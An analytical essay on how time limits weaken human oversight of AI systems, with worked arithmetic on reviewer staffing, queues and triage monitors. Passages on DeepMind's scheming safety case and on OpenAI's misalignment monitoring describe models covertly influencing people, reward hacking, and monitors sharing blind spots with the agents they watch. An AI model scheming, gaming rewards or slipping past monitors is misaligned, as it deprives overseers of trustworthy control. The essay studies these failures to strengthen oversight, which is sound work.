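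Some of the company's former staff had already urged it to keep that pledge. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment teams. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or narrow outside access. OpenAI included METR in the pilots. But Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and an evaluator that loses such a contact has to spend time building the same understanding with someone new.

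The pilots will add to the committee's work because it will receive Transluce's unredacted findings and any unresolved disputes about access. The findings give members a source that management did not write, but members will need time to read them and someone to investigate if the findings contradict what the company has said.

### When the evaluator is busy

Evaluators, like directors, can have competing commitments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In August, two weeks after its staff had started work at Anthropic, it published with Redwood Research an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In November it agreed to the assessment at OpenAI.

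A crisis at one developer could take METR's staff away from another, just as a crisis at one company distracts a director from a second board. But METR also learns things from working with several developers that it could not learn from one. For example, it was able to compare Anthropic's progress with that of other developers, which produced the lower estimate of 1.4.

These evaluations take up developers' time too. METR thanked employees at all four companies for the "substantial effort" they put into the risk report. If the employees who answer evaluators' questions also run the company's internal safety checks, more outside scrutiny can leave them less time for those checks.

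### What a count of board seats would miss

Researchers' usual measure would not identify most of these overseers as busy. The table applies it to the other work named in public sources. (Some of these people may hold further posts.)

| Overseer | Other work | Listed-company seats in that work |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Heads a department at Carnegie Mellon; posts at Gray Swan and Bosch | 0 |
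| Adam D'Angelo, as of 2024 | Chief executive of Quora, a private company; director of Asana, a listed software company | 1 |
| Paul Christiano | Senior technical adviser at CAISI | 0 |
| Anthropic's first five trustees | Each ran a nonprofit | 0 |

A retired executive with three listed-company seats would count as busy, spending about 684 hours a year on them. Running a university department or a company can easily take 2,000 hours a year, but would not make someone busy by this measure.

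A seat on OpenAI's board does not count as a listed-company seat, because the company is not listed. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Directors who sit on both the company and nonprofit boards would then gain a listed-company seat without doing any more work. Kolter and Christiano would still have none, because they are directors only of the nonprofit.

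A more useful figure would be the number of hours each member can give the committee in the weeks before a major release, or at short notice in an emergency. A professor who can clear a week when necessary may be a better overseer than someone with fewer commitments who cannot. A list of jobs does not show who can make time when needed, so outside posts alone are not evidence of inattention.

Outside work in a related field can also help overseers get more done in the hours they have. Kolter works on AI security, and Christiano has evaluated advanced models for the government. A committee of people with no other posts might have more time but understand less of what they read. If OpenAI employed its overseers full-time, they would have more hours but also more reason to please the company.

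Christiano's recusal covers OpenAI and all model evaluations, the parts of the government job most likely to teach Christiano something useful to the committee. The job may therefore benefit the committee less. Christiano's existing knowledge is still valuable. The remaining government duties will take time, though the recusal may have reduced the workload.

Relying on the same few experts can also make separate checks less protective. If one person helps design a government's tests and later judges a company's safeguards, the same mistaken assumption can affect both. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people understand these systems well enough to oversee them.

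The public cannot see whether OpenAI's overseers attend meetings. If the company went public, a US rule would require it to name members of its own board who miss too many meetings. The rule would not apply to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit.

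## When nominal oversight gives false assurance

A company can truthfully say that a person reviews its AI system even if that person finds almost nothing. Customers, regulators and the company's own engineers may then trust the system more than they should. False assurance means that others trust a check to catch more than it can. Investors can be misled in the same way by a board that looks independent but whose busy members respond to poor results about as weakly as insiders would.

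Some critics argue that a weak check can be worse than none. This is true only if the check finds few problems and other people become less careful because they believe it finds more. There is fairly good evidence that overstretched overseers miss a lot, but researchers have done much less work on whether trust in the check makes other people less careful.

### The arithmetic of a weak check

Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 (2%) are bad, and that a reviewer never rejects a good one. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad outputs leaves 4 among the 984 approved, or about 0.4%. A reviewer who catches 10% leaves 18 among 998, or about 1.8%. The weaker review still helps a little, but a customer who assumes that this second reviewer catches 80% will think the risk is less than a quarter of what it is.

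Suppose the developers used to catch half of the bad outputs themselves, which left a risk of about 1%. If they stop checking when the company hires the reviewer who catches 10% of them, the risk rises to about 1.8%.

More generally, let d be the share of bad outputs that developers catch when nobody else checks, d′ the share they catch once there is a reviewer, and r the share of the remainder that the reviewer catches. Hiring the reviewer increases the risk if

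(1 − d′) × (1 − r) > 1 − d

which is the same as

r < (d − d′) / (1 − d′)

| Developers' catch rate without a reviewer | Developers' catch rate with a reviewer | Share the reviewer must catch to avoid raising the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 40% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |

A reviewer who catches 10% therefore does more good than harm only if the developers hardly change their behaviour.

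Reassurance can also lead people to use the system more. If the company produces 1,200 outputs instead of 1,000 because it now has a reviewer, and the reviewer catches 10% of the bad ones, the number of bad outputs that reach customers rises from 20 to 21.6, even though each output is slightly safer.

A company may not notice that its review has become weaker. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions respond to the errors they find, while the number they miss can grow unnoticed. Suppose 2% of outputs are bad, and the number of outputs doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. The reviewer now has half as long for each output and catches 40% of the bad ones instead of 80%. The reviewer still finds 16 errors but misses 24 instead of 4, so a manager who counted only the errors found would see no change.

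Customers would be slow to notice too. Even if they recognised every bad output, they would have about a 40% chance of seeing none among 50 outputs approved by the reviewer who catches 10%. The chance would be about 82% with the better reviewer, so seeing 50 outputs with no bad ones is only weak evidence of a good review.

### What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority,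 and to give them the support they need.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two qualified people must separately confirm it, with some exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum caseload. A regulator could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, in which case 15 seconds per exam answer would probably not comply. But an organisation could also give a well-trained person full authority and far more cases than they can properly review, and claim to have met the requirements. Naito argues that Article 14 assumes reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve, and that review becomes nominal once their workload persistently exceeds their capacity. That argument is theoretical, and Naito has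 not calibrated the model behind it against real institutions.

There is no record of enforcement to settle the matter. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

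### Green's critique and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause. Green gave lack of time as one reason for the first flaw, telling the *Financial Times* that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and "have many cases to review" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

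In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because they would still make the final decision. That reasoning works only if judges can tell when the score is wrong.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead.

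One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about what overseers can do. Sterz and colleagues, who set out their four requirements for an effective overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), describe the research as mixed. They concede to critics that people sometimes override accurate outputs, and that there is little evidence that people and AI reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. But they also describe arrangements that help, such as a system that refers a case to a person when it cannot narrow the possibilities to one answer. The Swedish mammography trial and the study of default judgments also found that people working with AI can do better than people without it.

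These successes are compatible with Green's proposal, because in both cases researchers tested the arrangement before recommending it. Green's proposal differs from the AI Act in what it assumes when nobody has run such a test. Green would not let an agency rely on a human check until it had evidence that the check worked, whereas the AI Act requires the check and leaves its effectiveness largely to the organisations involved.

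Green's alternative also needs people's attention. Members of the public may skim a long technical justification, as directors skim their board papers. Reviewing one decision to adopt an algorithm is probably a better use of scarce time than glancing at thousands of its outputs, but the review cannot catch problems that appear only after the algorithm is in use.

### A safety case that relied on oversight

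AI developers also rely on human oversight when they argue that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind claimed that to cause such harm, a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human, and that tests showed Gemini did not have both.

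DeepMind's claim about stealth depended on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled to succeed. Six outside reviewers challenged this reasoning in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), after each spending about a day a week on the case for three months.

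Critics objected that DeepMind had not said who would review the model's work, how quickly reviewers could step in, or how they could shut the model down. AI systems are also harder to oversee than employees because they work faster, can produce more than people can read, and can share the same fault across many copies. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. If a model helps write the software that monitors AI, a flaw in that model could also weaken the monitoring.

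The reviewers also gave examples of severe harm that got past ordinary controls without stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion. Both were accidents, and neither shows how often ordinary controls fail.

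The review is a limited criticism of DeepMind, which had itself listed several of the same weaknesses. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a release decision or had published it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision. They also did not observe any oversight at Google, so they showed that DeepMind had not justified its reliance on human overseers, but not that the overseers were ineffective. Even so, nobody had published how often the overseers caught problems, so a reader who assumed the oversight worked would be doing so without that evidence.

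Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call nominal oversight "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. They argue that organisations can become worse at noticing errors while their records still show that a person reviewed everything. The article, which they describe as a perspective piece, does not measure how common fictional oversight is. The experiments on users that they cite are about automation bias, which is a separate issue from whether people trust an AI system too much because someone else reviews it.

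### The Uber test car

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber had used two operators in each car until late 2017, when it cut the number to one.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the Uber self-driving car crash that killed Elaine Herzberg probably happened because the operator failed to watch the road while distracted by a personal phone. The operator had spent 34% of the trip glancing at it (SiliconANGLE, 2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not recognise her as a pedestrian. According to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019), the board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The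 operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

Unlike a busy director, this operator had time for oversight. Watching the road was the main task, and the operator had been driving for only about 19 minutes. The difficulty was staying alert while a machine did nearly all the work. The NTSB found that Uber supervised its operators poorly and had no adequate way to deal with their complacency. Its final report also criticised Uber for removing the second operator, which gave the remaining one more to do and took away a backup.

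Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car and prevented its own system from braking hard immediately, relying on the operator instead, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 tests. The NTSB told the US Senate that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

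This is close to the worst case in the arithmetic, in which a company gives up a fairly good check and relies on a weak one. The operator's presence may not have been why Uber switched off the automatic braking, since the company told investigators that it wanted to prevent erratic driving. Still, it is hard to imagine Uber testing the car on public roads in that state with nobody at the wheel.

Prosecutors later charged the operator and not the company. Naito cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system without meaningful control over it. The term only partly fits this case, because the operator could have stopped the car.

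The NTSB also blamed Arizona's weak oversight of such tests. In its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, it called on the federal road safety regulator to require safety self-assessments from developers and to evaluate them. Without that evaluation, the self-assessments could also have given false assurance.

### The regulators who oversaw Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane as safe but had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, while roughly 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this delegated certification programme, or about 33 per FAA staff member.

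The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation experts, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on the software was adequate. The panel recommended reviewing whether the office had enough experienced engineers.

Understaffing was only part of the problem. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA's certification staff did not fully understand the change. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who did certification work for the FAA. More FAA engineers might have asked better questions, but with the same incomplete documents they could also have missed the danger.

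Regulators in other countries had accepted much of the FAA's work under agreements meant to avoid repeating it, so they checked less themselves. These agreements save a lot of effort when the first regulator does its job well, and nobody knows whether a fuller review abroad would have found the fault.

### Do people relax when someone else checks?

People say they trust AI more when a human is involved. In *In AI We Trust?* (2019), participants trusted a decision process more if a person trained the model or made the decision. Some respondents in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) considered a system more trustworthy if any human created or evaluated its output. Neither study measured whether people then checked the system less.

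*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) comes closer to real use. Its 63 participants tried an AI tool for reviewing research papers, which made them stop at set points to check its work. Even so, 22 of them gave one of the two highest ratings for trust in summaries they had not checked further. The checkpoints may have reassured them, but the study had no comparison group without checkpoints. People can also trust output for reasons unrelated to whether anyone reviewed it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy.

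*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which 292 people predicted how well American students did in a maths test. They could choose a prediction from an algorithm or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the chosen prediction without changing it, and the other could change it.

| | Could not change the prediction | Could change it |
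|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the result, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Human control made participants more willing to use the algorithm and more confident, but the results became slightly worse. Participants were also a little less likely to change the predictions with the largest errors (60%, against 64% for the rest). This is not very surprising, because they saw only the students' profiles, and the largest errors were mostly for students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested. The experiment shows that a human check can create false assurance, although here participants were reassured by their own control rather than by somebody else's review.

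Psychologists have tested more directly whether people free-ride on a shared check, a behavior they call social loafing. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search simulated X-ray images for rare targets. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

In the first experiment, the inspectors could not see each other's results, and neither relaxed. People working alone found about 40% of the targets, and teams found about 71%. In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks from what they thought was a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, although the latter difference could be due to chance. When the partner then stopped marking targets, second inspectors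 found an average of 3.1 of the next nine, about the same as people working alone (3.2), while first inspectors found 4.0. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a moderate effect.

The first inspectors are the closest match for developers who know a reviewer will check their work, and they did not relax in either experiment. Cymek also describes an earlier study of material inspections that found no drop in first inspectors' detection rate. These results count against the fear that developers stop checking once they have a reviewer. But the inspectors had nothing else to do, whereas developers have deadlines and could spend the time on other work.

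People who check after someone else seem more likely to relax. In one study that Cymek cites, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In another, two people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time, and each checked so much less that the pair did not check significantly more than one person alone.

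A similar effect appeared when the first inspector was a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had marked about 95% of them. Of the five defects the robot missed, students who followed it found 3.3 on average, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups searched almost all of each board and rated their effort as high, so the students who followed the robot may not have known that they were paying less attention.

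The robot was still worth having, because it caught far more defects than the students missed by relaxing, but a weaker first check might not be. Students working alone missed 16% of the five defects, and those who followed the robot missed 34%. If a first check catches a share r of all defects, and the second person relaxes by the same amount, the two together miss 0.34 × (1 − r) of them. This is more than 16% whenever r is below about 53%. Anthropic's testers, who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands, would be far below that threshold as a first check.

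However, the proofreading study suggests that people may relax less after a check they can see is weak. The danger is greatest when a poor check looks like a good one, for example when a company reports that a person approved every output but not how many errors that person catches.

None of these experiments told people that an overworked human reviews an AI system and then measured how carefully those people checked the system themselves. It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that a weak human check on AI can be worse than none. A company could test this by telling a random half of its developers that a reviewer will see their work, then counting the errors each half leaves.

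## How to staff AI oversight within a time budget

Before a company promises that people will review its AI system, it can work out how many people that takes:

reviewers needed = items × minutes per item / usable minutes per reviewer

The examples below use hypothetical numbers. Suppose that automated monitors flag 10,000 sessions a week and a reviewer needs 6 minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 1,000 hours a week. If each reviewer is on review duty for 25 hours a week and spends 80% of that time checking sessions, each one spends 20 hours checking sessions, so the company needs 50 reviewers.

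If the company has only ten reviewers, they have 200 hours between them, or 1.2 minutes per session. The coverage ratio Naito uses, which is the time available divided by the time required, is then 20%. The reviewers could check a fifth of the sessions properly or glance at all of them, and only the second would let the company say that a person had reviewed every session.

Twenty-five hours is less than a full-time job because reviewers also need time for training, breaks and comparing notes. Faas and colleagues warn that long periods of monitoring can be monotonous and stressful. People in their workshops wanted to understand how the AI reached its decisions and to talk to other overseers, both of which take time.

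The 6 minutes cover only deciding whether a session is a problem. If 2% of sessions then need three hours of follow-up each, that adds 600 hours of work a week, which requires 30 more reviewers. Many investigations can also arrive at once. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. At half an hour each, 30,000 episodes would occupy all 50 reviewers for 15 weeks.

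Hiring may not keep up for long if the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year. Naito calculates how much time a one-off increase in staff buys. If the team doubles and then stays the same size, and the load grows at an annual rate g,

extra years = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 30% growth, doubling the team buys 2.6 years. If agents' output doubles every year, it buys one.

### Why reviewers need slack

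A manager might want to raise the 80% figure, since reviewers seem to be idle for a fifth of their time on duty. The simplest model of a queue shows what that would cost. It has one reviewer who takes cases in order, while cases arrive at random and vary in length:

time to clear an item = service time / (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation, u, is the share of time on duty that the reviewer is busy. When a new case arrives, an average of u/(1 − u) cases are ahead of it, including the one in progress.

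| Utilisation | Cases ahead of a new one | Average time to clear a 6-minute case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 60 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 120 minutes |

At 100% utilization, the review queue grows without limit. A two-hour wait may not matter for a report that goes out next week, but it matters a great deal if an agent is already doing damage.

Cases wait less when more reviewers share a queue. With 50 reviewers, the same kind of model gives an average wait of under a minute at 80% utilisation and under two and a half minutes at 95%. The long delays in the table therefore apply mainly to cases that need a specialist, such as a biology case that only one person on duty can judge.

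Even a large team needs slack for a surge. At 95% utilisation, the company could manage with 43 reviewers instead of 50. But if the number of flagged sessions doubled for one week, 50 reviewers would end the week 750 hours behind, even if they used every hour on duty, and would need another three weeks to catch up. A team of 43 would be 925 hours behind and would need about 12 weeks.

### A committee's time budget

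The same arithmetic works for a committee. A member with 250 hours a year, half of them for safety, and 25 safety reviews has

250 × 0.5 / 25 = 5 hours per review

These inputs are illustrative too, although 250 hours is close to the 228 that directors reported in 2011. Five hours is enough to question a well-prepared assessment but not to carry one out. If a proper review takes 15 hours, the member has time for eight a year. If an incident takes 40 hours, the average for the 25 reviews falls to 3.4 hours.

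A committee of five members with five hours each has 25 hours per review, but it covers only five hours' worth of material if everyone reads the same papers. If each member spends two hours on a common summary and three on a separate part of the evidence, the committee covers 17 hours' worth. Assigning each part to a named member also makes free-riding harder.

### Seven ways to close the gap

An organisation that fails these calculations can add hours, reduce the work or allow more time for it.

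| Remedy | Effect on the time budget | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat limits | Free some of a member's hours | Mixed, and only from company boards | Exclude some experts |
| Full-time members | 64 hours per review instead of 5, at 1,600 hours a year | Indirect | Salaries, and dependence on whoever pays them |
| Dedicated staff | Two people add 128 hours per review | Fairly good, from bank supervision and patents | Salaries, and reliance on staff summaries |
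| Substitutes | Cover a sudden absence | Limited | Deputies must keep up with the work |
| Fewer items for review | Cuts the load directly | Mostly theoretical | Some items get no human check |
| AI triage | Cuts the load and keeps the riskiest items | Good in mammography, mixed for AI agents | False alarms and shared blind spots |
| Slower releases | Fewer reviews a year, or more days for each | Forecasts only | Lost sales and a weaker competitive position |

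### More hours for a committee

Seat limits are easy to enforce, but members may spend the freed hours elsewhere. In the earlier example of a director with two boards, only a quarter of any extra time went to the neglected board. At that rate, a member who gave up a 228-hour seat would spend 57 more hours a year on the committee, or about two more hours per review if all of them went to safety.

Critics object that limits exclude scarce experts. An ordinary limit on listed-company board seats would not affect Kolter or Christiano, whose other known posts include none. A limit on all outside work could exclude both and lose their knowledge. Requiring a minimum number of hours, and a promise to be available before major releases and in emergencies, would directly address whether members give oversight enough time. Members would have to report their hours honestly, since outsiders cannot check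 hours the way they can check board seats.

Full-time members would have far more time for oversight. The nearest evidence is that when directors lost a board seat through a merger, the other companies they served gained about 2% in value. Losing one seat is a much smaller change than leaving a university or another company to oversee AI. Full-time members also depend on the job for a living and may hesitate to anger whoever can end it. Having the nonprofit pay them and appointing them for a single fixed term would reduce that pressure, but fewer experts might accept the post.

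Dedicated staff are probably the best value for a committee. Two analysts working 1,600 hours a year each would provide 3,200 hours, compared with 625 for all five members' safety work. The collapse of bank supervision in Dallas shows the risk of losing such staff, though the district lost expertise as well as hours. The analysts should report to the committee and have their own access to test results. Otherwise they will spend their time condensing management's summaries. Members would still need to read some original evidence, because the analysts can also leave things out.

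Reviewers may each do less when two people check the same session. This need not happen in the 50-person team, where each session has one reviewer. If two reviewers each catch 80% of the bad sessions and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. If both relax and each catches 60%, together they still catch 84%, four points more than one reviewer catching 80%. The second reviewer helps unless each one's rate falls below about 55%, but a four-point gain would not justify doubling the staff. It makes more sense to keep second reviews for the most serious cases and a random sample.

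A substitute can help when a member falls ill, has a crisis at another job or must step aside because of a conflict of interest. The committee cannot rely on its other members to do the absent member's work, since other directors' attendance tended to fall too, except at companies in crisis. The best evidence for substitutes is that the visiting examiners curbed risk-taking in the Dallas district despite having little local knowledge. A substitute on an AI committee would need security clearance and regular briefings in advance, because nobody can learn a model's history on the day of an emergency.

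### Fewer items for people to check

When a company has too few reviewers, it can review every item quickly or some items properly. Suppose it has 25 reviewers, half the number it needs, and 200 of the 10,000 sessions are bad. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80% of the bad sessions they review if they spend 6 minutes on each session, and 60% if they spend 3.

| How the 25 reviewers spend 500 hours | Bad sessions caught |
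|---|---|
| All 10,000 sessions for 3 minutes each | 120 |
| A random 5,000 for 6 minutes each | 80 |
| The riskiest 5,000 for 6 minutes each, if they include 90% of the bad ones | 144 |

With these catch rates, reviewing half of the sessions is better only if that half contains more than 75% of the bad ones. A company that cannot sort its sessions that well should check them all quickly.

Reviewers can also vary how closely they examine each item. Conklin and colleagues propose four levels: log the item without review, check its single riskiest step, read the whole record, or pass it to a larger team. Their system, which is still untested, would send more items to people when an attack is more likely.

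Naito proposes capping the load that enters review. Each submission would count towards the cap according to its size, measured by features a computer can count, such as pages and references. In Naito's simulations, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. The inputs were assumptions, and the advantage disappeared in most runs if the cap's effect faded within about six years.

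Naito designed the cap for institutions that must accept work from anyone. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and could not simply stop accepting them. An AI company can limit how many of its own agents run at once, so it has less excuse for letting their output exceed what its reviewers can check.

Many businesses have instead been removing people from some decisions. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, 56% said this, still a majority. The fall may partly reflect different respondents.

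### AI triage and its blind spots

The Swedish mammography trial is the strongest evidence that AI can safely direct experts' attention. Companies have shown that triage reduces the work of overseeing AI agents, but they haven't shown how much it misses.

OpenAI monitors its own agents with four automated layers that come before a human response, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes in order: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews what the agent did, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI reported that its monitoring had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts for staff to review, with none at the highest level. That is about 46 alerts a week, which two or three reviewers could handle if each alert took an hour.

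OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out problems that both the employees and the monitor missed. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from OpenAI's own staged attacks, which are useful as tests but make it harder to tell how often real problems occur.

False alarms can use up the time that triage saves. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing it. They raised three false alarms for every two real catches. If each alert took 6 minutes to review, people would spend 15 minutes for each real case, which is not much time. The ratio would be worse in ordinary use if reward hacking is rarer there than in the study.

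Reward hacking can be very rare. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a paper on an AI model for office work, reports that the model's developers audited 4,352 agent runs and confirmed four cases, all from repeated attempts at the same task. At that rate, a million runs a week would include about 920 cases. The table shows the staff needed if a monitor catches 98% of these cases and people spend 6 minutes on each alert.

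| Honest runs that trigger a false alarm | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 900 | About 10,000 | 55 |
| 0.1% | About 900 | About 1,000 | 10 |

Cutting the false alarm rate by 90% would reduce the number of reviewers needed by 45 without causing any more missed cases. Better monitors may therefore save more human time than faster reviewers would.

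Agents that try honestly and fail are a likely source of false alarms, because a failed run can look like a dishonest one. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable monitor was better at telling the two apart. The paper judged capability by having the models attempt the task themselves. A Gemini model succeeded in nine of ten attempts, one smaller model in two, and another in none. This small test covered only one task, but it suggests that a company should not automatically choose the cheapest model for triage.

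The most capable monitor available to a company may, however, be closely related to the agent it watches. Both could then misjudge the same kind of action, so the monitor would not flag it for reviewers. Naito argues that people must also verify an AI verifier, or they approve work that nobody has reviewed. A monitor from another developer may have different weaknesses, though it could share some training data with the agent. Conklin and colleagues propose keeping every item the system handled without a person, so that reviewers can audit it later, and regularly sending some of those items to people anyway.

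### Slower releases

A company can also give overseers more time for each review by releasing models less often. If the committee had 12 reviews a year instead of 25, each member would have about ten hours per review. Delaying every release by two weeks would leave the average at five hours, because the number of reviews would stay the same. The delay would still help members who are busy when the evidence arrives and evaluators who need more days to run their tests.

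For a similar reason, Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for slower improvement in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November he proposed a US law and steps that Anthropic would take on its own (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

One of these is a waiting period. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that whenever Anthropic trains a model beyond the current frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it in capabilities research. Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer.

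A fourteen-day wait is at least twice as long as Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had for evaluating Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes ten working days, so a team of six would have about 480 hours. But the wait improves oversight only if evaluators have access to the model during that time and can extend the wait when they find a problem. The restriction also covers only one kind of use, so staff could presumably use the model for other work inside the company in the meantime.

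In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much such waits would slow AI development. The table gives median delays if the wait applied throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development.

| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
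|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland describes these forecasts as highly uncertain and would prefer a longer wait. The forecasts also estimate how much later powerful AI would arrive, not how much better people would oversee it.

The difference also matters for Anthropic's decision to delay the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The six weeks could still help overseers who have a backlog. Anthropic says it will use the time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards, but Constantin's report does not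 give the number who will review models or incidents.

Any delay sets a company back against its competitors, and Amodei points out that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that applied to all of them would spread the burden of delay among them. A company acting alone may find it hard to keep waiting.

### Measuring overseers' performance

A company can measure how well a reviewer finds errors by planting some, because it then knows the right answers. Ordinary records are not enough for this. In the Occamy audit, a person would have had to read more than 1,000 runs on average for each confirmed case, which is far too many for a practical test. Recorded incidents are a good source of test cases, and OpenAI uses them, along with simulated attacks, to test its monitoring. But they may favour faults that reviewers have already learned to recognise, so a company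 also needs test cases with new faults.

The number of tests determines what the company can conclude. A reviewer who catches 32 of 40 planted errors in a month has a catch rate of 80%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 65% to 90%. Fifty reviewers would complete 2,000 tests, which would narrow the uncertainty in their combined catch rate to about two points either way. The combined rate is precise enough to compare busy weeks with quiet ones, but individual scores are a poor basis for pay or dismissal.

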